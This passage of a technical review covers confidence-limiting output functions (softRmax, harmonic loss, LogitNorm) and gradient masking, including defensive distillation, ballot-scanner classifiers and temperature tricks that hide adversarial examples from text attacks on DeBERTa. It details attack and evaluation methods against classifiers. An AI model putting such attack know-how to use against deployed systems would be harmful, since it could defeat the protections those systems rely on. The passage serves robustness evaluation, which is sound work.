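$$e^{-\|z\|^2/2}\; e^{z_i}\; e^{-1/2}.$$

Only the middle factor depends on the class. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule divides each density by the sum of all K densities, and the other two factors cancel, leaving the softmax $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$.

The next step replaces the Gaussian with a function that has Cauchy-like tails. Wang and Loog use the inverse squared distance, leaving out the 1 that the Cauchy density adds to it:

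$$p_i = \frac{1/\|z-e_i\|^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} 1/\|z-e_j\|^2}.$$

This is softRmax. At $e_i$ itself the formula divides by zero, but $p_i$ tends to 1 as z approaches that point.

The limit of 1/K follows from the triangle inequality. Write r for the norm of z. Every $e_i$ is at distance 1 from the origin, so for r above 1 its distance from z lies between r − 1 and r + 1. The ratio of any two squared distances therefore lies between

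$$\left(\frac{r-1}{r+1}\right)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \left(\frac{r+1}{r-1}\right)^2,$$

and both bounds tend to 1 as r grows. Since $1/p_i$ is the sum over j of the K ratios $\|z-e_i\|^2/\|z-e_j\|^2$, it tends to K, and $p_i$ tends to 1/K.

For logits of 2, 0 and 0, the squared distances to the three centres are 1, 5 and 5. Their inverses are 1, 0.2 and 0.2, so the first class's probability is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. The table compares that probability under three output functions.

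| Logits | Softmax | Softmax, T = 10 | softRmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| 10, 0, 0 | 0.9999 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| 100, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.9999 | 0.34 |

Both versions of softmax become more confident as the first logit grows. softRmax is most confident at $e_1$ and becomes less confident beyond it.

This proof concerns the norm of the logits, whereas the definition of conservativeness concerns the norm of the input. In a linear classifier, the input can grow without changing the logits if it moves at right angles to every class's weight vector. In a ReLU network, the condition in Hein and colleagues' theorem, that no two rows of V are identical, rules this out for almost every ray, because Vx is then almost never zero and the logits grow with a. Along such a ray, the same network's confidence tends to 1 under softmax and to 1/K under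 softRmax. If the last hidden layer has bounded outputs, as with tanh units, the logits are also bounded and neither limit applies.

### softRmax as a variable temperature

A short calculation that is not in Wang and Loog's paper connects softRmax to temperature scaling. The squared distance from $z$ to the class centre $e_i$ is $S - 2z_i$, where $S = \|z\|^2+1$ is the same for every class. A larger logit therefore means a nearer centre, so softRmax ranks all K classes in the order of their logits. Replacing softmax with softRmax in a trained network would not change any predicted label.

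The inverse squared distance can also be written as

$$\frac{1}{S-2z_i} = \frac{1}{S}\cdot\frac{1}{1-2z_i/S}.$$

No logit can exceed the norm of z in size, so $2z_i/S$ goes to zero as the norm grows. For small u, 1/(1 − u) is approximately $e^u$, which gives

$$p_i \approx \frac{e^{z_i/T(z)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T(z)}}, \qquad T(z) = \frac{\|z\|^2+1}{2}.$$

Far from the class centres, softRmax therefore acts like softmax with a temperature that depends on the input. Along a ray, the gaps between logits grow in proportion to the norm, but the temperature grows with the square of the norm, so the scaled gaps shrink. For logits of 10, 0 and 0, the temperature is 50.5 and the approximation gives the first class a probability of 0.379, compared with an exact value of 0.384. The approximation is not accurate near the class centres. For logits of 2, 0 and 0, it gives 0.53 instead of 0.71.

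The formula also shows why softRmax is a poor substitute for softmax in a network that was trained with softmax. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, measured an average logit norm of 12.8 on the test images of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. At that norm, softRmax cannot give any of the ten classes a probability above about 0.12, even for images similar to the training data. softRmax also depends on the absolute level of the logits. Softmax gives the same probabilities for logits of 2, 0 and 0 as for 102, 100 and 100, but softRmax gives the first class 0.71 in the first case and about 1/3 in the second.

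For these reasons, Wang and Loog use softRmax in the training loss. The network then learns to place each training image near the centre of its own class, where the logits have a norm of about 1.

### Harmonic loss

Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, proposed a closely related output for different reasons. Let h be the vector of features that the network computes just before its final layer. Each class has a learned centre $w_i$, and its probability depends on the distance $d_i = \|h-w_i\|$:

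$$p_i = \frac{1/d_i^{\,n}}{\sum_j 1/d_j^{\,n}}.$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. The formula becomes softRmax if n is 2, h is the vector of logits, and the centres are fixed at $e_1, \dots, e_K$.

Baek and colleagues proposed harmonic loss to train networks that learn faster and are easier to interpret. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the correct class's probability reaches 1 only as its logit goes to infinity, so the weights can keep growing. Harmonic loss lets the probability reach 1 at a finite point, where the features coincide with the class centre. On MNIST, a one-layer network trained with harmonic loss was about as accurate as one trained with softmax (92.49% and 92.50%), and its weights looked like average pictures of the digits. Baek and colleagues also ran experiments on small algorithmic tasks and with GPT-2, a language model. They did not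 measure confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

The formula implies the same limit as softRmax when the features move far from all the centres, but the exponent n determines how quickly the output approaches it. Suppose two class centres lie at 1 and −1 on a line. With n = 2, the more probable class gets a probability of 0.60 at 10. Baek and colleagues recommend an exponent close to the square root of the number of dimensions in the data, and used 28 for GPT-2. With n = 28, the probability is 0.996 at 10 and still 0.64 at 100, so a polynomial with a high power can behave much like an exponential over a wide range.

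Whether confidence falls far from the training data also depends on the choice of distance. Baek and colleagues call harmonic loss scale-invariant because multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the probabilities unchanged. But Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* that multiplying only the features does change the probabilities when the distance is Euclidean, which is the only reason confidence can fall along a ray. They also tried several other distances and found that cosine distance gave the best balance of accuracy and energy use on images. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between the features and a class centre, so doubling the features changes nothing, and a network can remain fully confident however far they go.

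### Misclassified digits

Wang and Loog tested conservativeness on MNIST with two networks, one trained with softmax and the other with softRmax. Both had four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. They altered the test images with the one-step FGSM attack at increasing perturbation limits ε, and recorded each network's average confidence on the images it misclassified. At ε = 100, the softmax network misclassified every image with a confidence of 1, while the softRmax network's average confidence on its misclassified images was close to 0.1, the same as a random guess.

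An ε of 100 is far outside the range of ordinary adversarial examples. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it moves a 784-pixel digit by a Euclidean distance of 2,800, which is 100 times the largest possible norm of an MNIST image. The original digit therefore hardly affects the altered input, which lies almost exactly on a ray. The result thus confirms the theory's two predicted limits in trained networks at a finite distance.

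The test is less informative about inputs that a digit classifier might receive in practice, such as letters or photographs. It also averages confidence over mistakes only, but rejecting mistakes by their low confidence requires knowing how much higher the confidence is on correct answers. Wang and Loog suggest out-of-distribution detection for later study.

### Where unfamiliar images land

softRmax receives only the logits, and an unfamiliar image can have the same logits as a familiar one. Suppose a network that sorts cats, dogs and horses gives a photograph of a bridge logits of 0.95, 0.02 and 0.03. The squared distance to the cat centre is 0.0038, and the distances to the other two are about 1.86 and 1.84. softRmax assigns "cat" a probability of 0.996. Ordinary softmax would assign it only 0.56 for the same logits, though a network trained with softmax would usually have larger ones.

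The limit of 1/K cannot prevent this, because the bridge is not in the tail of the logit space. A photograph's pixel values are bounded, and the softRmax loss does not force unfamiliar photographs away from the class centres. Whether they tend to land near the centres has to be measured.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied where ordinary networks map inputs far from the training data. They trained image and text classifiers and networks that predict continuous quantities, then tested them on data increasingly different from the training data. They measured this difference by how easily a simple classifier could learn to tell the test data from the training data.

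As the data became more unfamiliar, the networks' predictions moved towards a constant close to the best prediction a network could make without using its input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, that best prediction gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training examples. If the K classes are equally common, each probability is 1/K, the value Wang and Loog ask for in the tail.

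Kang and colleagues traced the effect through the layers of networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The features of familiar images lay mostly in the few directions that the next layer's weights amplify, while those of rotated digits or noisy photographs did so less often and therefore shrank from layer to layer. This left mostly the effect of the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds regardless of its input. When they set the features of a late layer to zero, the remaining constants produced probabilities close to the class shares.

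This does not contradict the theorem about rays, because Kang and colleagues' mathematical analysis assumes inputs of limited norm, and rotating a digit does not increase its norm. Multiplying the rotated digit's pixel values by a large enough number would usually still bring a ReLU network's confidence close to 100%.

Networks also become only somewhat less confident on unfamiliar images. In Hein and colleagues' tests, the average confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network fell from 0.95 on its own test images to 0.80 on house numbers, 0.76 on CIFAR-100 and 0.74 on classrooms. These values are all far above 0.1, the confidence it would have if it gave all ten classes equal probability. Wei and colleagues found that the average norm of the logits in a similar network fell only from 12.8 on CIFAR-10 to 10.9 on house numbers.

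Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Altering MNIST digits with FGSM made the features larger and moved the predictions further from the constant, although the altered digits were easy to tell from the originals. The researchers suggest that the attack aligns the features more closely with the network's weights. When a network predicted age from photographs of faces, blurring the photographs moved its predictions closer to the constant, but adding specks of noise did not. It predicted higher ages for the specked faces, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Kang and colleagues do not claim to be able to predict which kinds of unfamiliar input will produce small features.

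### Logit normalisation

Wei and colleagues found a way to make the difference in norms much larger. Cross-entropy rewards a network for enlarging its logits even after it has the labels right. Their method, LogitNorm, removes this reward by dividing the logits by their own norm inside the training loss:

$$-\log \frac{e^{z_y/(\tau\|z\|)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/(\tau\|z\|)}}.$$

Dividing the logit vector z by τ‖z‖ gives logits of 2 and −1 the same loss as logits of 200 and −100, so training can lower the loss only by changing the direction of z. The divisor acts as a training temperature that differs between inputs.

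The constant τ has to be small. The normalised logits cannot be far apart, so the loss is always at least $\log(1+(K-1)e^{-2/\tau})$. With ten classes and τ = 1, this minimum is about 0.80. Wei and colleagues used τ = 0.04 for CIFAR-10. After training, they dropped the normalisation and applied ordinary softmax to the raw logits.

The comparison covers networks trained with cross-entropy and networks trained with LogitNorm. Both use softmax confidence as the detection score. The figures are rates of wrong acceptance, with the threshold set as in the ODIN tests.

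| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 50.3% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Average of six sets | 49.5% | 15.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 79.1% | 46.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365 (scenes) | 81.1% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Average of six sets | 79.8% | 58.5% |

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, at 94.75% with cross-entropy and 94.69% with LogitNorm. LogitNorm made out-of-distribution inputs much easier to detect on most of the test sets, but it barely helped a CIFAR-100 network detect images of scenes as out-of-distribution.

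The logit norms help explain the improvement. With LogitNorm, the average norm was 1.48 on CIFAR-10 and 0.49 on house numbers. With ten classes, logits of norm 0.49 cannot produce a confidence above about 0.16, while logits of norm 1.48 can reach about 0.35. A simple penalty on large logits also made the norms small, but they were nearly equal, at 1.90 on CIFAR-10 and 1.74 on house numbers. The network trained with this penalty wrongly accepted 57.6% of unfamiliar images on average, more than the one trained with plain cross-entropy, so small logits alone did not help. The LogitNorm loss does not require familiar images to have larger logits than unfamiliar ones, so the difference in norms seen in these experiments is not guaranteed.

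The small logits also make the raw confidences far too low. On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm had a calibration error of 66.95% before temperature scaling, compared with 3.20% for cross-entropy. With an accuracy of about 95%, that error implies an average confidence of about 28%. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.41% for LogitNorm and 0.66% for cross-entropy.

LogitNorm is not conservative in Wang and Loog's sense. After training, the network applies softmax to its raw logits, so the confidence of a ReLU network still tends to 1 along almost every ray. Keeping the normalisation after training would not produce the limit of 1/K either. Far out on a ray, the logits approach a fixed direction, and dividing by their norm does not change it. For two logits in the direction (2, −1), with τ = 0.04, the normalised gap is about 33.5 at any distance, so the confidence is practically 1. LogitNorm's good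 results on photographs come from differences between images of bounded norm, which a classifier's behaviour far out on a ray does not determine.

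## How an output function can hide adversarial examples

Gradient masking makes an attack miss adversarial examples that exist, so robust accuracy looks high even though a better attack can still fool the network. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes a common pattern in which researchers test a new defence with attacks such as FGSM and PGD, and others later break it with an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of that defence.

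Several kinds of result suggest that an attack is missing adversarial examples. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if a black-box attack finds more adversarial examples, the white-box search is going wrong. If an attack keeps finding more of them when given more steps, the reported robust accuracy depends mainly on when the researcher stopped. The clearest sign is an attack that fails even with no limit on the change. At an L∞ limit of 255/255, the attacker can replace the image with any other, including an ordinary picture of a different class, so true robust accuracy must be zero. True robust accuracy also cannot rise as ε grows, because a larger limit permits every change that a smaller one does.

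### How temperature affects the gradient

At temperature T, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss is $(p_y-1)/T$ for the true class's logit and $p_i/T$ for any other. Since $1-p_y$ is the sum of the other classes' probabilities, the gradient that an attack follows is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y).$$

Each term pulls the input towards one wrong class and is weighted by that class's probability. The temperature changes both the total weight, which affects the gradient's size, and how the weight divides among the wrong classes, which affects the gradient's direction. For logits of 5, 2 and 0, with the first class correct, the weights are as follows.

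| T | Total weight of the wrong classes | Share of second class | Share of third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶ (stored as 0) | – | – |
| 0.1 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 88% | 12% |
| 100 | 0.66 | 50.5% | 49.5% |

At low temperatures the gradient points in a good direction for an attack, because nearly all the weight goes to the strongest competitor. The gradient is tiny, but FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each component, so its size matters only because of rounding. Most networks run in 32-bit arithmetic, where adding anything smaller than $2^{-24}$, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, to 1 gives 1. With two classes, the true class's probability is $1/(1+e^{-m/T})$, where m is the logit margin, so it is stored as exactly 1 once m/T exceeds 24 log 2, or about 17.

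Once the true class's probability $p_y$ rounds to 1, its derivative, $(p_y-1)/T$, is zero. The gradient still directs the attack to raise the competitor's logit, but no longer to lower the true class's logit. The competitor's probability stays above zero at larger gaps because the 32-bit format can store much smaller numbers near 0 than it can distinguish near 1. That probability starts to lose precision at a gap of about 87 and becomes zero at about 103, though some hardware already rounds it to zero at 87. The whole gradient is then zero, and the attack stops changing the input.

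High temperatures cause a different problem. At T = 100, the gradient is large enough to compute, and the factor 1/T does not change any signs. But the gradient points almost equally towards the second and third classes, although the second is much closer to overtaking the first. With 1,000 classes, most of the gradient would point towards classes that the attacker cannot reach within ε. The attack often succeeds anyway because it still moves away from the true class. With only two classes, the direction is the same at every temperature because there is only one wrong class.

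### Zero gradients without a defence

Mahmood and colleagues came across the rounding problem in undefended networks. Many American voting machines scan paper ballots to detect whether the voter has filled in the bubble next to a candidate's name. The researchers trained several classifiers for this task on 40-by-50-pixel greyscale images, then attacked 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles using PGD with ε of about 8/255. For a 20-layer ResNet trained on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step for all 1,000 images. A linear classifier trained on the same images never produced a zero gradient.

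To find the cause, Mahmood and colleagues recalculated the network's last layer by hand for two similar-looking marks. The gradient was zero for the mark with logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a gap of 97.8, but not for the one with logits of 18.5 and −18.1, a gap of 36.6. This fits the calculation above, because at 36.6 only the true class's term has rounded to zero, while 97.8 is in the range where hardware may round the other term to zero as well. They add that PyTorch, a common software library, uses a reduced-precision format by default on Nvidia chips, which can make zero gradients more frequent. They did not test 64-bit arithmetic.

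To fix this, they replaced cross-entropy with the negative logit margin. This is the DLR loss without its denominator, which needs a third class. They ran the same version of PGD, which adjusts its step size, with both losses. The table gives robust accuracy for networks trained on either clear bubbles alone or a mix of clear bubbles and ambiguous marks. CaiT is a transformer, and VGG-16 is a convolutional network.

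| Network and training set | Loss in the attack | ε = 8/255 | ε = 32/255 | ε = 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, mixed | Cross-entropy | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, mixed | Logit margin | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, mixed | Cross-entropy | 100% | 2.0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16, mixed | Logit margin | 100% | 2.3% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, clear | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, clear | Logit margin | 100% | 92.1% | 0% |
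| CaiT, mixed | Cross-entropy | 100% | 49.9% | 0% |
| CaiT, mixed | Logit margin | 100% | 49.9% | 0% |

The first three networks show symptoms of masking under cross-entropy. Their accuracy stays above zero even when the attack can change the input without limit, and in two cases it rises with ε. CaiT shows neither symptom, and its results are the same with either loss. A network with masking can still have some real robustness. The ResNet trained on clear bubbles had zero gradients everywhere, but the logit attack still found no adversarial examples at 8/255 and few at 32/255.

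### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of masking through the output function began as a defence. Distillation was originally a way to compress a large network by training a smaller one to reproduce its probabilities. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted it to protect a network from adversarial examples. They trained one network at a high temperature, up to 100, and recorded the probabilities it gave each training image at that temperature. They then trained a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, and used this second network at T = 1 for classification.

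The derivative of the softmax output contains a factor of 1/T, so for given logits, a higher temperature makes the output less sensitive to the input. They expected the second network to encode this low sensitivity in its weights and keep it after the temperature returned to 1. They presented this as an intuition that needed further formal analysis.

To test the defence, they used a targeted attack that makes large changes to a few pixel values, at most 112 per image. For each of 100 test images per dataset, they tried to make the network predict each of the nine other classes. On MNIST the attack succeeded in 95.89% of attempts against an ordinary network and 0.45% against one distilled at T = 100. On CIFAR-10 the rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. The defence worked better at higher temperatures. On MNIST the attack succeeded in 82% of attempts at T = 2, but only 7% at T = 10. Distillation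 changed accuracy on unaltered images by less than 1.4 percentage points. The following year, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the method also protected against FGSM.

Papernot and colleagues found that, after distillation at T = 100, the average size of the gradient on CIFAR-10 was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 test images, compared with 8 for the ordinary network. They took this as a sign that the distilled network was smoother around the data. But a saturated softmax would also produce gradients this small, since a logit gap of about 92 is enough to reduce the wrong class's probability to 10⁻⁴⁰. The researchers also used 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about 10⁻³⁸.

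The change of temperature should produce such gaps. At T = 100 the loss depends only on the logits divided by 100, so a network can reach the same loss as an ordinary one by making its logits 100 times larger. When the network is served at T = 1, softmax receives those enlarged logits undivided, which makes its output extremely sharp. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) checked for this enlargement on MNIST by adding up the absolute values of each image's logits. The average total was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one, about 83 times as large.

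Carlini and Wagner made the attack work with only small changes. They divided the distilled network's logits by T again before computing the gradients of the softmax output. They also simplified the formula that chooses which pixel to change, and considered pixels one at a time instead of in pairs. The attack then succeeded in 96.4% of attempts at T = 100 and changed 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded in 86% of attempts and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks. But dividing all the logits by T cannot change a label, so these adversarial examples already existed when the original attack failed to find them.

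Papernot and colleagues had written that it was "not clear" how an attacker could exploit knowledge of the defence. They had also made the attack more vulnerable to masking than it needed to be. The original attack used the gradients of the logits, but they told Carlini and Wagner that they had switched to the gradients of the softmax output when testing the distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner's own logit-based attack, published a month after their short paper, succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, listed defensive distillation as an example of gradient masking.

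Attackers did not need the logits to break the defense. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that much simpler attacks also work, such as TGSM, a targeted relative of FGSM. The derivatives suggest why. The cross-entropy for a target class t has derivative $(p_t-1)/T$ with respect to that class's logit and $p_y/T$ with respect to the true class's logit. When the network is certain of the true class, these are −1/T and 1/T, so the targeted gradient is largest where the untargeted one vanishes. The few-pixel attack was targeted too, but it followed the gradient of $p_t$ itself, which has an extra factor of $p_t$ that is close to zero.

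### Sharper and flatter text classifiers

Distillation changes both the weights and the served output. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) separated the two changes using text classifiers. Their main experiments used DeBERTa, a transformer, to classify Rotten Tomatoes film reviews as positive or negative. They attacked it with three methods that replace words (BAE, TextFooler and PWWS) and one that alters characters (DeepWordBug).

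They first kept the model's weights fixed and ran it at extreme temperatures. The sharpened version had an average confidence of 99.98% and the flattened version 50.00007%. Accuracy on unaltered reviews was 88.96% in every case, because changing the temperature did not change the predicted labels. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Served output | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
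| Ordinary | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Sharpened | 37.7% | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| Sharpened, attacker recalibrates | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.5% | 21.6% |
| Flattened | 31.2% | 21.0% | 25.2% | 32.2% |
| Flattened, attacker recalibrates | 31.5% | 21.9% | 27.6% | 31.5% |
| Flattened, attacker searches for T | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.9% | 22.0% |

Since all these versions give the same label to every text, sharpening cannot have removed any adversarial examples. It tripled accuracy under TextFooler only by disrupting the search for them. TextFooler and PWWS select words to attack by measuring how much each one influences the output. Raina and colleagues compared the word rankings for the ordinary and sharpened models and found average rank correlations of only 0.29 and 0.28, where 1 would mean the same order. With two classes, exact arithmetic would preserve the order of the confidence values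 at any temperature, so the likely cause is rounding, which leaves the stored confidence at 1 for many different changes to a review.

Flattening damaged the search less. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers just above one half are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so if the software used it, confidence could take roughly a dozen distinct values between 50% and the average of 50.00007%. An attack can still use a score this coarse.

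With more than two classes, flattened confidence follows the top logit's lead over the mean, as in ODIN, while an attacker needs to close the gap to the second-highest logit. This may help explain why flattening helped less than sharpening on AGNews, a set of news articles in four topics, where flattening raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 59.2% and sharpening raised it to 84.8%. The number of classes does not fully explain the results, however, since on tweets labelled with six emotions, flattening raised accuracy only from 5.8% to 6.8%, and sharpening raised it only to 16.6%.

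The attacker in these experiments could undo the temperature in two ways. One was recalibration, which is ordinary temperature scaling fitted to labelled examples. The other was to search for the temperature at which an attack left the lowest accuracy. In either case, the attacker found adversarial examples on the rescaled model and submitted them to the original model, which gives them the same labels as the rescaled one.

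Recalibration was enough for the sharpened model but failed on the flattened one, whose average confidence was still 50.00004% afterwards. A temperature that exactly reverses the flattening exists, but the fitting procedure did not find it. Raina and colleagues suggest that gradient descent had trouble because the correct value lies in the narrow range between 0 and 1. Searching for the temperature directly solved the problem, but it is slower, and an attacker who uses it against an online service has to send many suspicious-looking queries, whereas recalibration needs only ordinary texts.

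### Masking by accident in adversarial training

A developer can make a model's outputs extremely sharp without meaning to. Raina and colleagues tested a recent form of adversarial training called DDi-AT and measured 56.5% accuracy under the TextFooler attack, compared with 17.8% for the ordinary model. The DDi-AT model's average confidence was 99.97%. After the attacker recalibrated its outputs, accuracy fell to 18.4%.

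They traced the overconfidence to DDi-AT's gradient normalisation, which rescales the gradient of the weights to a fixed length at every update. Ordinarily this gradient shrinks as the network becomes confident, which slows the growth of the logits. Normalisation presumably prevents this slowdown. Adding it to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, raised accuracy under TextFooler to 47.2%, but recalibration brought it back down to 18.8%. A more established method of adversarial training, without normalisation, gave 19.9% both before and after recalibration.

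DDi-AT also showed a classic symptom of masking. When Raina and colleagues built adversarial texts against the ordinary model and tested them on the DDi-AT model, three of the four attacks worked better than they did against DDi-AT directly. Accuracy under DeepWordBug was 66.7% for the direct attack and 48.5% for the transferred one. Recalibration lowered it to 22.9%, so accuracy under a transferred attack can reveal masking and still greatly overstate robustness.

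### A gain that survives recalibration

Raina and colleagues then trained DeBERTa with a temperature of T = 200 in the training loss, without distillation, and compared it with a model trained at T = 1. Both models used gradient normalisation, and the attacker recalibrated both before attacking. Accuracy under TextFooler was 26.8% for the high-temperature model and 18.8% for the other. Under PWWS it was 31.5% versus 21.4%, and under DeepWordBug 35.2% versus 21.1%. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 88.6% to 87.6%.

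Gains from training with a temperature can be real, unlike the earlier ones, because the temperature changes the weights. Part of that change only makes all the logits larger, as in a distilled network, and recalibration cancels this part. Any gain that remains must come from a different decision boundary or from other masking that a single temperature cannot undo.

Raina and colleagues suggest that training at a high temperature pushes the logits of different classes further apart, so an attacker has to change them by more. They leave a rigorous explanation to later work. The larger gap cannot be the full explanation, because if every logit becomes 100 times larger, so does the effect of replacing a word, and the attacker needs the same replacements as before. Robustness improves only if the gap grows by a larger factor than the model's sensitivity to changes in the text.

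The size of the benefit is also uncertain. The 26.8% varied by about 4.6 points between training runs. On the emotion dataset, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 5.8% to 6.4%, which is within the variation between runs. Combining T = 200 with existing forms of adversarial training helped on Rotten Tomatoes, in one case raising accuracy under TextFooler from 15.1% to 27.4%. For a model trained on DeepWordBug's altered texts, the high temperature improved resistance to the other three attacks but slightly reduced resistance to DeepWordBug itself, from 37.4% to 36.4%. Carlini and Wagner found no benefit in their distilled digit classifiers, which were slightly easier to attack than ordinary ones.

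### Attacking the logits or searching over temperatures

If an output function preserves the order of the logits, an attacker can ignore the function and lower the logit margin directly. The gradient of that margin doesn't depend on the output probabilities, so sharpening or flattening them doesn't change it. This applies to softRmax and to softmax at any temperature.

One of Carlini and Wagner's experiments on an ordinary MNIST network shows that softmax can make an attack much less successful even without a defence. Two of the seven objectives they tested had the same formula, the largest score among the other classes minus the target's score. One used softmax probabilities as the scores and the other used logits. With the same optimiser and the same method of keeping pixels within their valid range, the probability version succeeded in 44% of attempts in the average case and 18% for the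 hardest target classes, while the logit version succeeded in 100% in both cases. They found that the target's logit changes almost linearly from an image to its adversarial version, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat where the attack begins.

Many text attacks need probabilities, and an evaluator using one can search over temperatures, as Raina and colleagues did. An outsider can sometimes do the same without seeing the logits. The logarithm of each softmax probability equals $z_i/T$ minus a constant shared by all classes, so the outsider can calculate the gaps between the logits up to a common scale. If a service rounds the top probability to 1 and the rest to 0, the outsider can no longer recover these gaps and has to use a substitute model or an attack that needs only labels.

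Neither method detects every kind of masking, because gradients can also become useless in the layers before the logits. Raising ε to its maximum is another quick check, as the ballot classifiers showed. To find out whether a new output function has improved the decision boundary, a researcher has to train one network with it and one without it, then attack both with these methods. If the advantage disappears when the attack uses the logits or a better temperature, it existed only because the earlier attack failed to find adversarial examples that were there.

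## The argument from cautious tails to adversarial robustness

Wang and Loog claim that training with softRmax instead of softmax makes a network harder to attack, without adversarial training or any extra penalty in the loss. Their argument has four steps:

1. Gradient attacks change an image in whichever direction raises the loss.
2. Under softRmax, the loss rises towards the tail as well as towards the decision boundary, because confidence in the correct class falls both ways.
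3. An attack therefore pushes some images towards the tail, where they keep their correct label.
4. softRmax also holds the norm of the logits near 1, so training cannot lower the loss by enlarging the weights. It has to widen the margin between the images and the boundary instead.

The earlier steps describe how a certain kind of attack fails to find adversarial examples, and only the last step is the claim that the network has fewer of them.

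### Where the gradient leads

Two classes are enough to check what softRmax does to the loss. Suppose the two logits add up to 1, so that a logit margin of m means logits of (1 + m)/2 for the true class and (1 − m)/2 for the other. The centre of the true class is then at m = 1, the decision boundary is at m = 0, and softRmax gives the true class the probability

$$p_y = \frac{(m+1)^2}{2(m^2+1)}.$$

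| Logit margin | Probability of the true class | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.22 | 1.49 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 2.7 | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Wang and Loog are right about the shape of the loss. It is zero at the class centre and rises on both sides, whereas the ordinary softmax loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

Suppose an image has a margin of 1.2 and the limit ε lets an attacker move the margin by 1.5 in either direction. At 1.2 the loss increases towards the tail, so FGSM moves the image out to 2.7, where the label is still correct and the boundary is further away. BIM takes smaller steps and ends in the same place. Moving the other way would have brought the margin to −0.3 and changed the label, so the image has an adversarial example that both attacks miss.

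A targeted attack can fail in the same way. At a margin of 1.2 the wrong class has a probability of 0.8%, and moving outwards raises it to 17%. Further into the tail, that probability can approach 50% but never pass it. The random starting points used by PGD don't help much either. In the linear model from the discussion of FGSM, random shifts moved the margin about 2% as far as the worst-case shift of the same size. Here that is a change of 0.03 in the margin, too little to bring the image back to the inner side of the centre.

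Wang and Loog reply that the tail is the right direction for the attack, because the loss rises steadily towards it. The loss does slope upwards in that direction at the starting point, but moving outwards raises it only to 0.19, while moving inwards raises it to 1.49. With two classes, every misclassified input has a higher loss than every correctly classified one, because the true class's probability is below 1/2 for misclassified inputs and above 1/2 for correctly classified ones. An attack that found the highest loss within ε would therefore find an adversarial example whenever one existed.

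With ten classes, even a search that always finds the highest cross-entropy loss could fail to find a misclassified input. A correctly classified input far out in the tail can have a loss of nearly log 10, or 2.30, while a misclassified input that gets 0.45 for the true class and 0.5 for a wrong one has a loss of only 0.80. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack, and attribute several flawed evaluations to inconsistent losses. Croce and Hein point out that raising the cross-entropy lowers the confidence in the correct class, which is a different goal from changing the label.

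Attacking the logit margin avoids this problem, because the direction that lowers the margin is the same at 1.2 as at 0.5. An attack could also use ordinary softmax cross-entropy on the softRmax network's logits. It would need a low temperature, because logits with a norm of about 1 are close together and the gradient would otherwise spread over all the wrong classes.

The loss misdirects the attack because it has its minimum at a finite point, with a slope on the far side. This has little to do with tail inputs, since a slightly altered photograph stays near the original. An output function that matched softRmax up to a logit norm of 10 and then became fully confident would not be conservative, but it would misdirect BIM in the same way on any image whose logits stayed within that norm.

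### Two definitions of masking

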